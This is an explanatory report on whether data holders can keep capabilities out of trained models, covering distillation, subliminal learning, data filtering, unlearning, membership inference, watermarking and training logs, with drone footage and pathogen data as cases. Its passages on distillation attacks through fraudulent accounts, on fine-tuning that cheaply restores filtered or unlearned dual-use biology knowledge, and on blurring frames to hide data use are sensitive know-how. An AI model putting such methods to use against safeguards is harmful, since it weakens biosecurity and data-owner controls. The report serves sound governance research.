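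### Learning from outputs alone

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", passes on skill without any weights changing hands. Suppose a teacher looks at a blurred vehicle and returns 70% truck, 25% armoured carrier and 5% car. A human label would only be "truck". The teacher's answer also shows that this truck looks rather like an armoured carrier, so each picture teaches the student more. Training minimises

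loss = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for label i and sᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With a chatbot, the student can simply train on the text of the teacher's answers.

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps to explain why a limit on each account is a weak defence. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure the effort that went into copying Claude, not how much ability the copies gained. Still, companies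 would be unlikely to make that much effort if the method did not work.

Hosting would therefore not stop a partner from running its own drone video through Ukraine's detector and training a new detector on the boxes and labels it returned. But the new detector would inherit the mistakes in those labels. If Ukraine's detector missed 30% of the equipment in view, the new one would be trained to treat that equipment as empty ground, unless people corrected the labels. Its training images would also show the partner's terrain rather than Donbas.

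In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of transfer, "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out answers that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

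Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same weights. A plausible reason is that the same weights produce both a model's numbers and its statements about animals, so a change that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also brings its animal preferences closer. In a model that started from different weights, the numbers have no such link to animal preferences.

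Nief and colleagues showed that a shared starting point isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect depended on the size of the adapter they trained, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it named them in 50.4% of its answers when the instruction was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed it. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

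A data holder that screens a model's outputs for secrets may therefore still let something else through, at least if the recipient is fine-tuning the same base model. But these experiments transferred only preferences, and a preference for wolves is much simpler to pass on than the ability to find a camouflaged howitzer. Ordinary distillation, which uses outputs about the task itself, is a more serious risk.

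## Does keeping data out of training keep the capability out of the model?

Recipients can get skill from a model by running it, fine-tuning it or copying its answers, but only because somebody trained it on the right data. A developer can instead leave that data out of training, which is called data filtering, so that it reaches neither the weights nor the recipient.

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology and medicine, because AI companies worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the sensitive material, then compare how well they perform on that subject and on everything else.

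### What a filtered model can still do

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a specialist list, about 8% of the total. In a more careful version, a second program checked the content of some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

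The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a stricter version of the test made the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter version, but their general knowledge, common sense and reading held up.

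Removing whole documents wastes good text and can miss short passages that matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from scattered quotations in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. On questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

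In these experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models. Without filtering, larger models are better at medicine, but filtered models have little medical text to learn from, so the gap widens with size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in cells. Such models learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

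In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers scored the rankings against laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filtered models therefore got roughly a third of the improvement on viruses by learning from other proteins, although the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60%).

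The effect also varied by virus family. One family accounted for most of the lost performance, and the largest filtered model predicted mutations in some other families almost as well as the unfiltered model did. A developer that checks only the average could miss that its filter barely affected the material it was most worried about.

### What it takes to put the capability back

Anyone with the weights can try to undo the filter by training the model on the kind of material it removed. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. They concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attempt costs about $50, and restoring their own largest protein model cost at most $79.

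In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary steps they trained the model for one step on some of the removed documents to raise its loss, whereas ordinary training lowers it. Undoing this suppression took 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. General performance hardly changed, though the model did slightly worse at biology than with filtering alone.

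| Experiment | Weights in the largest model | What the retrained model had to match | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Answers to questions on dual-use biology | Up to about 300 million tokens, or $50 of computing |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Predictions of hidden amino acids in viral proteins | $47–79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1 billion | Predictions of words in medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
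| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Predictions of words in medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably largely because the tests are so different. A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as a novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. But a language model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers from it, and that makes the next word much easier to predict. Answering questions requires the facts themselves. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the suppressed models caught up with the unfiltered ones on medical papers, but even after further training they did worse on medical questions than models that had only been filtered. The small figures in the lower rows therefore make the knowledge seem to come back faster than it does.

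Researchers disagree about whether filters on larger models are harder to undo. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models for longer, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount of data. But that difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the number of tokens needed to undo Glarou and Jaggi's document filter fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as their models grew. The dispute hardly matters yet for a military user, since even a thousand times $79 would be trivial for an army.

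### The price of suitable data

All these costs are for someone who already has the right data to undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing it, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become the main obstacle. The research set from which they took their documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, thousands of times as much as the computing. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection and find experts to help.

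Suppression makes the data matter even more. If medical papers are free to download, needing 20 times as many of them is a small nuisance. If a recipient has only 200 pictures of a new vehicle and needs 4,000, it may be stuck. (Glarou and Jaggi tested only text, so the ratio for pictures could be very different.)

A recipient with the right document may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered dual-use questions well when given a passage containing the answer, because filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to use a text they were given. An army could similarly give a filtered chatbot its own manuals to consult. Leaving a city out of the training data for Niantic Spatial's Vega would also do little to stop the model from working there, since customers supply their own pictures.

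Evo 2, a DNA model, shows that filtering training data gives little protection when the missing data is easy to get. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with partners and trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across all forms of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes how the developers released the weights, the code and the training data. They had excluded from that data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when users asked for the genomes of human viruses.

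Other researchers have already trained Evo 2 on some of the data its developers excluded. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning the model on human viruses improved its predictions for human viruses it had not seen. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. Other developers can also choose to include such data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data included human pathogens, and argues that they are less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not write new ones.

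When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses from the training set, the models did worse mainly on those viruses, which is encouraging for anyone trying to control the data. A model probably also needs data from a particular family to become good at that family, so the owner of that data has real control if it is scarce.

### Combat footage and street scans

None of these experiments used images, so applying their results to drones and cameras is only an inference. Suppose an American company trains a general vision model, leaving out all frames from Avengers Labs at Ukraine's request, and then publishes it. The model will still recognise a tank in a clear photo, as the civilian models in the TNO study often did. It will be worse at finding a small, half-hidden vehicle from above, especially one with a type of cage that Russian crews started fitting last month. How long that weakness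 lasts depends on what other data people can use to train the model.

Public footage is the obvious substitute. Units on both sides post drone videos online, but they mostly choose clips that end in a hit. A detector needs hours of footage of empty fields and burnt-out wrecks as well, or it will raise too many false alarms. The clips are also unlabelled. At 30 seconds a frame, labelling enough to match Ukraine's 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year, which an army could afford but a start-up might not.

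A recipient might need far fewer pictures than were withheld. When 68,000 unlabelled pictures were left out of training in Inkawhich's radar experiments, the recipient needed about 6,000 more labelled ones to reach the same accuracy. Labelling those at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. But they have to show the right vehicles from the right sensor, and a recipient without access to the front may have no way to get them.

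Filtering Ukraine's frames out of Western models would do little to limit Russia, the country Ukraine most wants to hold back, because Russia has its own footage. Its drones film the same front from the other side, and its army can photograph its own caged tanks. Filtering would have more effect on an armed group or a distant state with no drones in the war, unless Russia shared its footage.

Synthetic pictures can supplement a small collection, as Fang and colleagues' aerial images did, but only if someone knows what to generate. An artist or an image generator can add a known type of cage to pictures of tanks in many different villages, but can only guess at a design that nobody outside the front has seen. Scarcity therefore gives the most protection to footage of new designs, and that protection fades once pictures of those designs spread.

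Filtering is useful only against people who cannot get into the data room, and Ukraine's partners can. A British company inside Avengers Labs has access to the frames, so it could bring in a filtered model and train the missing skill back in.

It would also be hard to filter tanks out of a general image collection completely. They appear in news photos, films, museums and video games, sometimes only in the background. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. Removing more material than necessary can make up for a poor classifier, but the model also loses some of its other abilities. A filter strict enough to catch every tank might also remove many tractors and excavators.

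For street-level scans, the answer depends on whether the data holder wants to protect a place or a skill. Leaving a place out of training protects it only if outsiders cannot film it themselves, so it protects a flat or a military base better than a public fountain. Even then, a model trained on thousands of other rooms may still predict a room's general shape.

Matching views across seasons and angles is easier to replace. It requires many pictures of the same places with known camera positions. Niantic Spatial now has sources of these other than player scans, and mapping companies collect them with camera cars. Computer-generated images help more with streets than with tanks, because the software that draws a scene sets the exact camera position. If Niantic Spatial trained its next model without any player scans, players who object to having contributed might be satisfied, but the model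 would probably still have most of the military capability.

### Grading biological data by risk

If filtering works only while the data is scarce, it makes sense to restrict the most sensitive data before it becomes public. After a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) discusses such restrictions on data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes a more detailed proposal, which sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

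| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (nearly all biological data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on who the user is |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
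| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before access, in a secure environment |

The rules would apply only to newly created data, so the viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. They would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. An independent board would write the rules. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

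Many scientists have good reason to dislike such controls. Open data lets other laboratories check a result and build on it. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), guidance for U.S. government-funded research favours open repositories, with exceptions for sensitive data. Existing controls can also be slow. Committees that protect the privacy of genetic data at the U.S. National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge complaints that some of the committees' decisions look arbitrary. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access, but also describes American biological data as already too scattered among systems that do not work together. Virologists also lose useful tools when developers leave viruses out of the training data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional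 landscapes of viruses* names biosafety as one of the things that have held back the use of such models in virology.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. This exemption answers the strongest objection only if officials act within days. They also argue that common standards would make the data easier to use and that controlling the most dangerous data would make it safer to publish models openly. The last argument fits the evidence from filtering, because an open model without viral knowledge is a smaller risk if the data needed to restore that knowledge is hard to get.

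It is less clear which data to restrict. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, supports graded access but is unsure whether controls covering only human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that some models can already predict how well a virus will thrive using only genetic sequences. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, restricting only the measurements would not keep the capability out of the model.

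Developers could instead give users different levels of access to the capability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models with removable modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics. Removing a module approximates training the model with that subject filtered out of the data, so a company could train once, give trusted users the full model and give everyone else a reduced one. A defence ministry could do the same with a module for target recognition. But a company would have to remove the module before publishing the weights, because anyone who received the complete file could leave it in.

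Bloomfield and colleagues propose that researchers train models on the most hazardous data only inside secure environments, much like Ukraine's data rooms, and that the resulting weights stay there. Ukraine's rules allow weights to leave with a permit. Keeping the weights inside could suit a laboratory that can send its questions to the secure environment, but not a drone that has to work when jamming cuts its connection.

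## Can a dataset's part in a model be proved, measured or removed?

Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethics professor in Delft, told Trouw that a model starts with one dataset and then takes in so much more that nobody can trace the original contributions. DroneXL took this to mean that proving a scan is or isn't in a model becomes "nearly impossible", which would mean nobody could disprove Vantor's denial. DroneXL's conclusion is roughly true for the public, but much less true for the companies.

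Testing whether a model was trained on a particular record usually requires access to both. The Dutch player who scanned his flat may still have the video, but he can't query a model built for drones. Vantor may one day hold the weights, but it says it has no access to the scans. Niantic Spatial has the models and probably the old scans. If it kept ordinary training logs, it can look up which files went into which model without running a test.

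### Has the model seen this record?

An outsider who does have both can use membership inference, the kind of test that GRAIMATTER recommended for medical models. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a model tends to predict them slightly better than similar records it has never processed. The simplest version of the test flags a record as likely training data if its loss falls below a threshold.

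Researchers often score such tests by their AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen new record. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

| Model under test | What the tester used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia language models, up to 2.8 billion weights | Six published tests | 0.49–0.51 |
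| Small language models, up to 1 billion weights | 128 extra models trained for comparison | 0.55–0.70 |
| Video language models | The model's answers | 0.68 |
| OpenVLA robot controller, single steps | The robot's movements | 0.92 |
| OpenVLA robot controller, whole demonstrations | The robot's movements | 0.999 |

The Pythia result comes from *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Pythia's developers published its training data, the order in which the models processed it, and copies of the models saved during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy from partway through training and compared passages it had already processed with passages still to come. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. None of the six tests told the groups apart significantly better than chance.

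*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs far more computation. The researchers trained 128 comparison models on random halves of a text collection, so about half of the models had processed any given passage. They could then see how much a passage's loss usually drops when it is in the training set. Even so, the AUC stayed just under 0.7 when each model went through its data once, as large language models usually do. A single passage among millions barely changes the weights. When the researchers trained one small model with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

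Training data is much easier to detect in robot controllers, because engineers often fine-tune them on a small dataset many times over. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on half of a collection of demonstrations. By comparing the model's movements with the recorded ones, they identified about 70% of the training steps while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They could also identify whole demonstrations without the recorded movements, because the model moved more smoothly on the ones it had trained on.

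A drone controller that a partner fine-tunes on a few hundred recorded flights would resemble OpenVLA more than Pythia. A target detector falls somewhere between the two, because it outputs bounding boxes rather than movements, but a partner might well train it on the same frames dozens of times. The closest figure for footage is the 0.68 in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026), but those models describe videos rather than detect targets in them.

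### The problem of false alarms

A test can beat chance and still be poor evidence against a particular company. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a test on Llama 3.1 8B that correctly flagged 12.4% of training records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If an auditor checked 1,000 records, 100 of them from the training set, the test would flag about 12 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so only about 58% of its flags would be right.

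The false-positive rate is the chance that a model trained without the record would still trigger the test. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows that this rate is 1%, because measuring it would mean training many such models, and an accuser has neither the rest of the training data nor the money. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this makes the method unsound as proof.

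The usual shortcut is to run the test on records that the model can't have trained on, such as articles written after its release. But these differ from the older records in other ways. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from after 2023 as new ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a program that only counted words, without access to a model, identified 94.7% of the older articles with a 5% false positive rate. It detected changes in what people write about. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with speech. A test on a well-known collection reached an AUC of 0.938, but a check of the sound alone, with no model, reached 0.998.

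Membership inference tests would be at least as unreliable on street scans. Scans from 2021 and 2026 come from different phones and show different shopfronts, so a test could tell them apart without detecting which ones the model trained on. Scans of the same place can be too similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag new records that closely resemble training records. If hundreds of players scanned a fountain, a tourist's video of it might look like training data too. The test could then support the claim that the model had trained on that fountain, but not on one player's video. Rebuilding a room's shape from a map network has the same limitation.

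### Testing a whole dataset

A data holder usually wants to know about a whole collection rather than a single record, so it can combine weak signals from many records. Suppose a test compares a training record with a similar new one and picks the right one 51% of the time. Over 10,000 pairs, it would be right about 5,100 times. Guessing would be right about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50, and would reach 5,100 about 2% of the time. With 40,000 pairs, the chance of getting 51% right by guessing drops to about 1 in 30,000. These odds assume that the pairs are independent, which isn't true of pairs drawn from consecutive frames of a drone video.

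Testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset requires new records of the same kind for comparison. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three dataset-level methods on 25 language models, using test sets much smaller than a training corpus. The methods were right in only 201 of 335 cases. In one group of 32 trials with a proper comparison set, the best method was right 28 times, but it raised false alarms when the comparison set differed from the suspect data. Another method flagged every dataset in those 32 trials, including the half that the models had never trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of where data came from are still better evidence than statistical tests.

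Some newer methods create their own comparison data. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) generates artificial images to estimate what share of a collection an image generator was trained on. This method would not transfer directly to a target detector, which produces no images.

A simpler option is for Ukraine to pick some flights at random and keep them off Avengers Labs when it loads new footage. Those flights would differ from the rest only by chance, so a partner's model should do equally well on both unless it had trained on the platform's footage. Zhang and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts of an article in this way, because the published version may have influenced other texts in the training set. Secret footage is much less likely to have influenced other training data. Ukraine would need to query the partner's model, but it could make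 that a condition of access to the platform.

### Marking data in advance

The randomness can also go into the data itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers. If a model assigns a lower loss to the real number than to all the others, the chance that this happened by luck is 1 in a billion. In general, if the true mark ranks among the top *k* of *N* equally likely marks,

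false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

The calculation doesn't require knowing how the company trained the model, because the data holder made the random draw. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof: statistical watermarks, and long passages that a model reproduces word for word, as Llama 3.1 did with *1984*.

Some records already contain identifiers that can be used to test whether a model trained on them. For each identifier in a text, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 127 others in the same format. A model that never trained on the text should rank the real one first only about 1 time in 128, and a collection with many identifiers allows many such tests. An archive of equipment reports full of serial numbers might be tested in the same way, if the numbers are random enough.

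A visible number is easy to delete, so watermarks spread the signal over the whole dataset. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) choose 250 secret pairs of common words and make small edits so that the two words of a pair appear in the same text more often. A model trained on the edited text then also uses those words together more often. To test a model, they have it write 20,000 short texts and compare the secret pairs with all other pairs. If 5% of all pairs appear together unusually often, about 12 or 13 of the secret pairs would be expected to do so by chance, so 40 would be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

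Huang and colleagues detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models, using a test with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The best rival method that needed only a model's written output succeeded on 36. When the marked text made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, they could still detect the mark in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones. They did not test marks in the much larger datasets used for pre-training, and they warn that a determined opponent can rewrite the text until the mark disappears.

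Pictures can carry marks too. *VICTOR* (2025) alters some videos before publication and checks whether a suspect video-recognition model responds differently to them than to the originals. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes marks for 3D point clouds, the format many scanners use to store a place. Ukraine could mark its frames before partners train on them. A partner could try to hide its use of them by blurring or redrawing the frames during training, but this would make its own detector somewhat worse.

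It is too late to mark the player scans, since a mark can't be added to data that a model has already used. Finding a mark also shows only that a company used the data, and failing to find one doesn't show that the company left the data out. Vantor would need proof that the scans were left out to settle Trouw's question.

### Training records an auditor can check

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a log while a model trains. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the weights before a training step, the data used, and the weights afterwards. A digital signature chains each entry to the one before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. The software also reruns a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded weights. An auditor can then check whether a given record was in the training data or was left out.

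Rerunning 1% of the steps is enough to catch large-scale cheating. A developer who falsifies 100 steps has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of escaping these checks, and one who falsifies 500 has a 0.7% chance. On a language model with 2 billion weights, keeping the log slowed training by at most 19%. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with the sealed program that signs the entries, which is a strong assumption if the developer owns the computers.

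A plain ledger such as the one in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) shows that nobody has altered the records, but not that the training ran as they describe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains how zero-knowledge proofs let a company commit to its data and weights and later answer an auditor's questions without revealing either. That would suit a defence ministry very well, but Liu and Sharma cite one such system that takes up to a second per training step for a model with only 10 million weights, which is too slow for large models.

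Even a complete log of a model's training can omit data that influenced it through an earlier model. Suppose Niantic Spatial started logging today and trained a new model without any player scans. If it started from the weights of an older model trained on scans, those weights would already carry the scans' influence. If it trained the new model on the older model's answers, the log would list the answers but not the scans. An auditor would need logs for every earlier model that contributed weights or answers, directly or indirectly, back to random weights. Matching fingerprints would probably also miss a cropped or recompressed picture, unless the auditor could inspect the training data itself.

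Van den Hoven's remark describes how companies train models now, not an unavoidable limit. A company that keeps good records can show which data it used, but the players cannot make it keep those records.

### How much did the data contribute?

Even when a dataset is known to have been in the training set, how much it helped has to be measured separately. Measuring this directly requires training at least two models, one with the data and one without. More are usually needed, because two runs on identical data can produce different weights and scores if the starting weights or data order differ.

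Attribution methods try to predict the result without the second run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training record *i* a dial *wᵢ*, set to 1 if the record is in and 0 if it is out. Let *f* be the finished model's loss on a test picture. Then, approximately,

*f*(**w**) ≈ *f*(**1**) + Σ *Iᵢ* (*wᵢ* − 1)

where *f*(**1**) is the loss with all the records in and *Iᵢ* is the rate at which the loss changes as dial *i* turns. If two scans have rates of −0.02 and −0.01, removing both should raise the loss by 0.03.

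MAGIC calculates these rates exactly by working backwards through every step of training. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training pictures and retrained a small image classifier, the predicted and real losses had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. The best older methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights, MAGIC reached 0.97.

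These results are excellent, but the method needs the training data and a complete record of the run, so it is a tool for the developer. It also takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which looks for an approximation that needs less, points out that MAGIC has to go back through the whole run separately for each prediction. Removing all the player scans would also be a much bigger change than removing a random 1%, and a straight-line estimate may not be accurate for a change that large.

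A more basic difficulty is that a dataset's contribution to a model depends on when it is measured. Suppose a hypothetical company trains a positioning model, either starting with player scans or having to gather all its pictures by other means. The table gives the share of test pictures that the model locates correctly in each case.

| Invented example | With player scans | Without player scans | Difference |
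|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| After two years | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| After three years | 90% | 89% | 1 point |

Someone who compares the models after three years will find that the scans contributed almost nothing. But the scans let the company reach 80% a year earlier, which may have won it the customers whose recordings later made the scans unnecessary. Van den Hoven could therefore be right both that the scans greatly sped up development and that they perhaps contributed little.

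Inkawhich's radar experiments showed a similar decline with real data. Pre-training on images from the test collection helped less when the recipient had more labelled images. So Ukraine's frames probably help a partner most in its first months on the platform.

Overlap between datasets makes it even harder to assign credit. Suppose the invented company's model scores 90% with player scans and car footage, 89% with either alone, and 60% with neither. Removing either dataset lowers the score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 30. One remedy is to add the datasets in both orders and average the gains from each. The scans add 29 points if they come first and 1 if they come second, so their share is 15. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the company deleted the scans. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise found that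 repetition in the data makes attribution methods less accurate.

### Taking the data back out

The surest way to remove a dataset's influence is to train again from random weights without it. This is easy for a map of one place, which trains in minutes. An operator could delete one player's scan of a fountain and rebuild the map from everyone else's, though the larger network that all the maps share would still need separate treatment. For a model that pools data from millions of places, the developer has to repeat the whole training run, then retrain every later model that started from the old weights or was trained on its outputs.

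Unlearning is a cheaper substitute for retraining a model without the unwanted material. The developer trains the finished model a little further to weaken that material while trying to preserve everything else. Often this only hides the material. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion weights on questions about dual-use biology, and the original model answered 64.8% correctly. A common unlearning method cut this to 38.9%, but 25 steps of fine-tuning brought it back to 61.0%. The paper's own method resisted fine-tuning better, but after 100 steps the score was 58.4%, so most of the ability had returned. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, resisted fine-tuning for far longer.

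*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the same weakness in other methods. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning. A partner that adapts a detector to its own cameras might therefore unknowingly restore what Ukraine had asked it to remove. Even the initial drop may overstate how much a model has forgotten, since *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that models often gave the supposedly forgotten answers once a conversation supplied some context or a correction.

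These studies measure whether a model has lost a capability. A data holder may instead want a model that is no different from one that never trained on the holder's records, which is hard to check from outside. If membership tests can't detect a record in a large model before unlearning, their failure to detect it afterwards doesn't show that unlearning worked.

Developers can make removal easier by planning for it before training, as Roland and colleagues did with their removable modules. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the developer reserves some of the weights for a sensitive subject, and text on that subject can change only those weights. Training switches the reserved weights off for all other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Setting them to zero after training removes the model's knowledge of the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026)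 describes a way to move such knowledge into removable parts of an existing model.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a way to train a language model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains a separate part, called an expert, on its own data and shares only the expert's weights. The combined model did 41% better on average than one trained on public data alone. Removing the expert trained on news lowered performance on news tasks and hardly affected other tasks.

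A data room could work the same way. Ukraine could train an expert on its footage and let partners attach it to their own models, and the footage's influence would stay in one known file. Everyone could see that a model contained the file, and comparing the model with and without it would give a rough measure of the footage's contribution. But the partner would have to agree to remove the file when the licence ran out. If the partner kept a copy, or had already trained another model on the combined model's answers, removing the expert would change nothing. A partner with suitable footage of its own could also train much of the skill back in, as with a filtered model.

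Withdrawing the dataset itself does even less. In 2019 Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos of people walking across its campus, and Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photos of faces. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), by Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or another dataset of faces. It found that researchers had continued to use both withdrawn datasets through copies and altered versions that other people kept online, and that models pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still available.

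Similarly, the site that hosted Books3, the pirated book collection, took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The Pythia models, which were trained on it, are still public, and Wang and colleagues used them as standard test models in 2026.

If Niantic Spatial deleted every player scan, its existing models would still locate cameras just as well, unless a regulator ordered the company to delete the models too. Deleting the scans would stop the company from training new models on them, but it would also destroy the records an auditor would need to test the existing models.

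## Do data licences, copyright and privacy law reach the trained model?

A data holder that can't get its data back out of a finished model may still have a legal claim against whoever uses or sells the model, based on the contract under which the data was obtained, copyright or privacy law. All three are hard to apply to model weights because they were designed for records and copies.

### What Pokémon Go players agreed to

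Niantic opened scanning to all players at level 20 and above on 9 September 2020, according to Pokémon GO's *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (2020). Prima Games' *Pokemon GO Update* reprints terms of service from the scanning period, dated 9 May and probably from 2023. Players kept ownership of whatever they uploaded and gave Niantic a licence that was

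- non-exclusive, so a player could give the same scan to somebody else
- perpetual and royalty-free, so Niantic never had to pay or stop, even after a player closed the account
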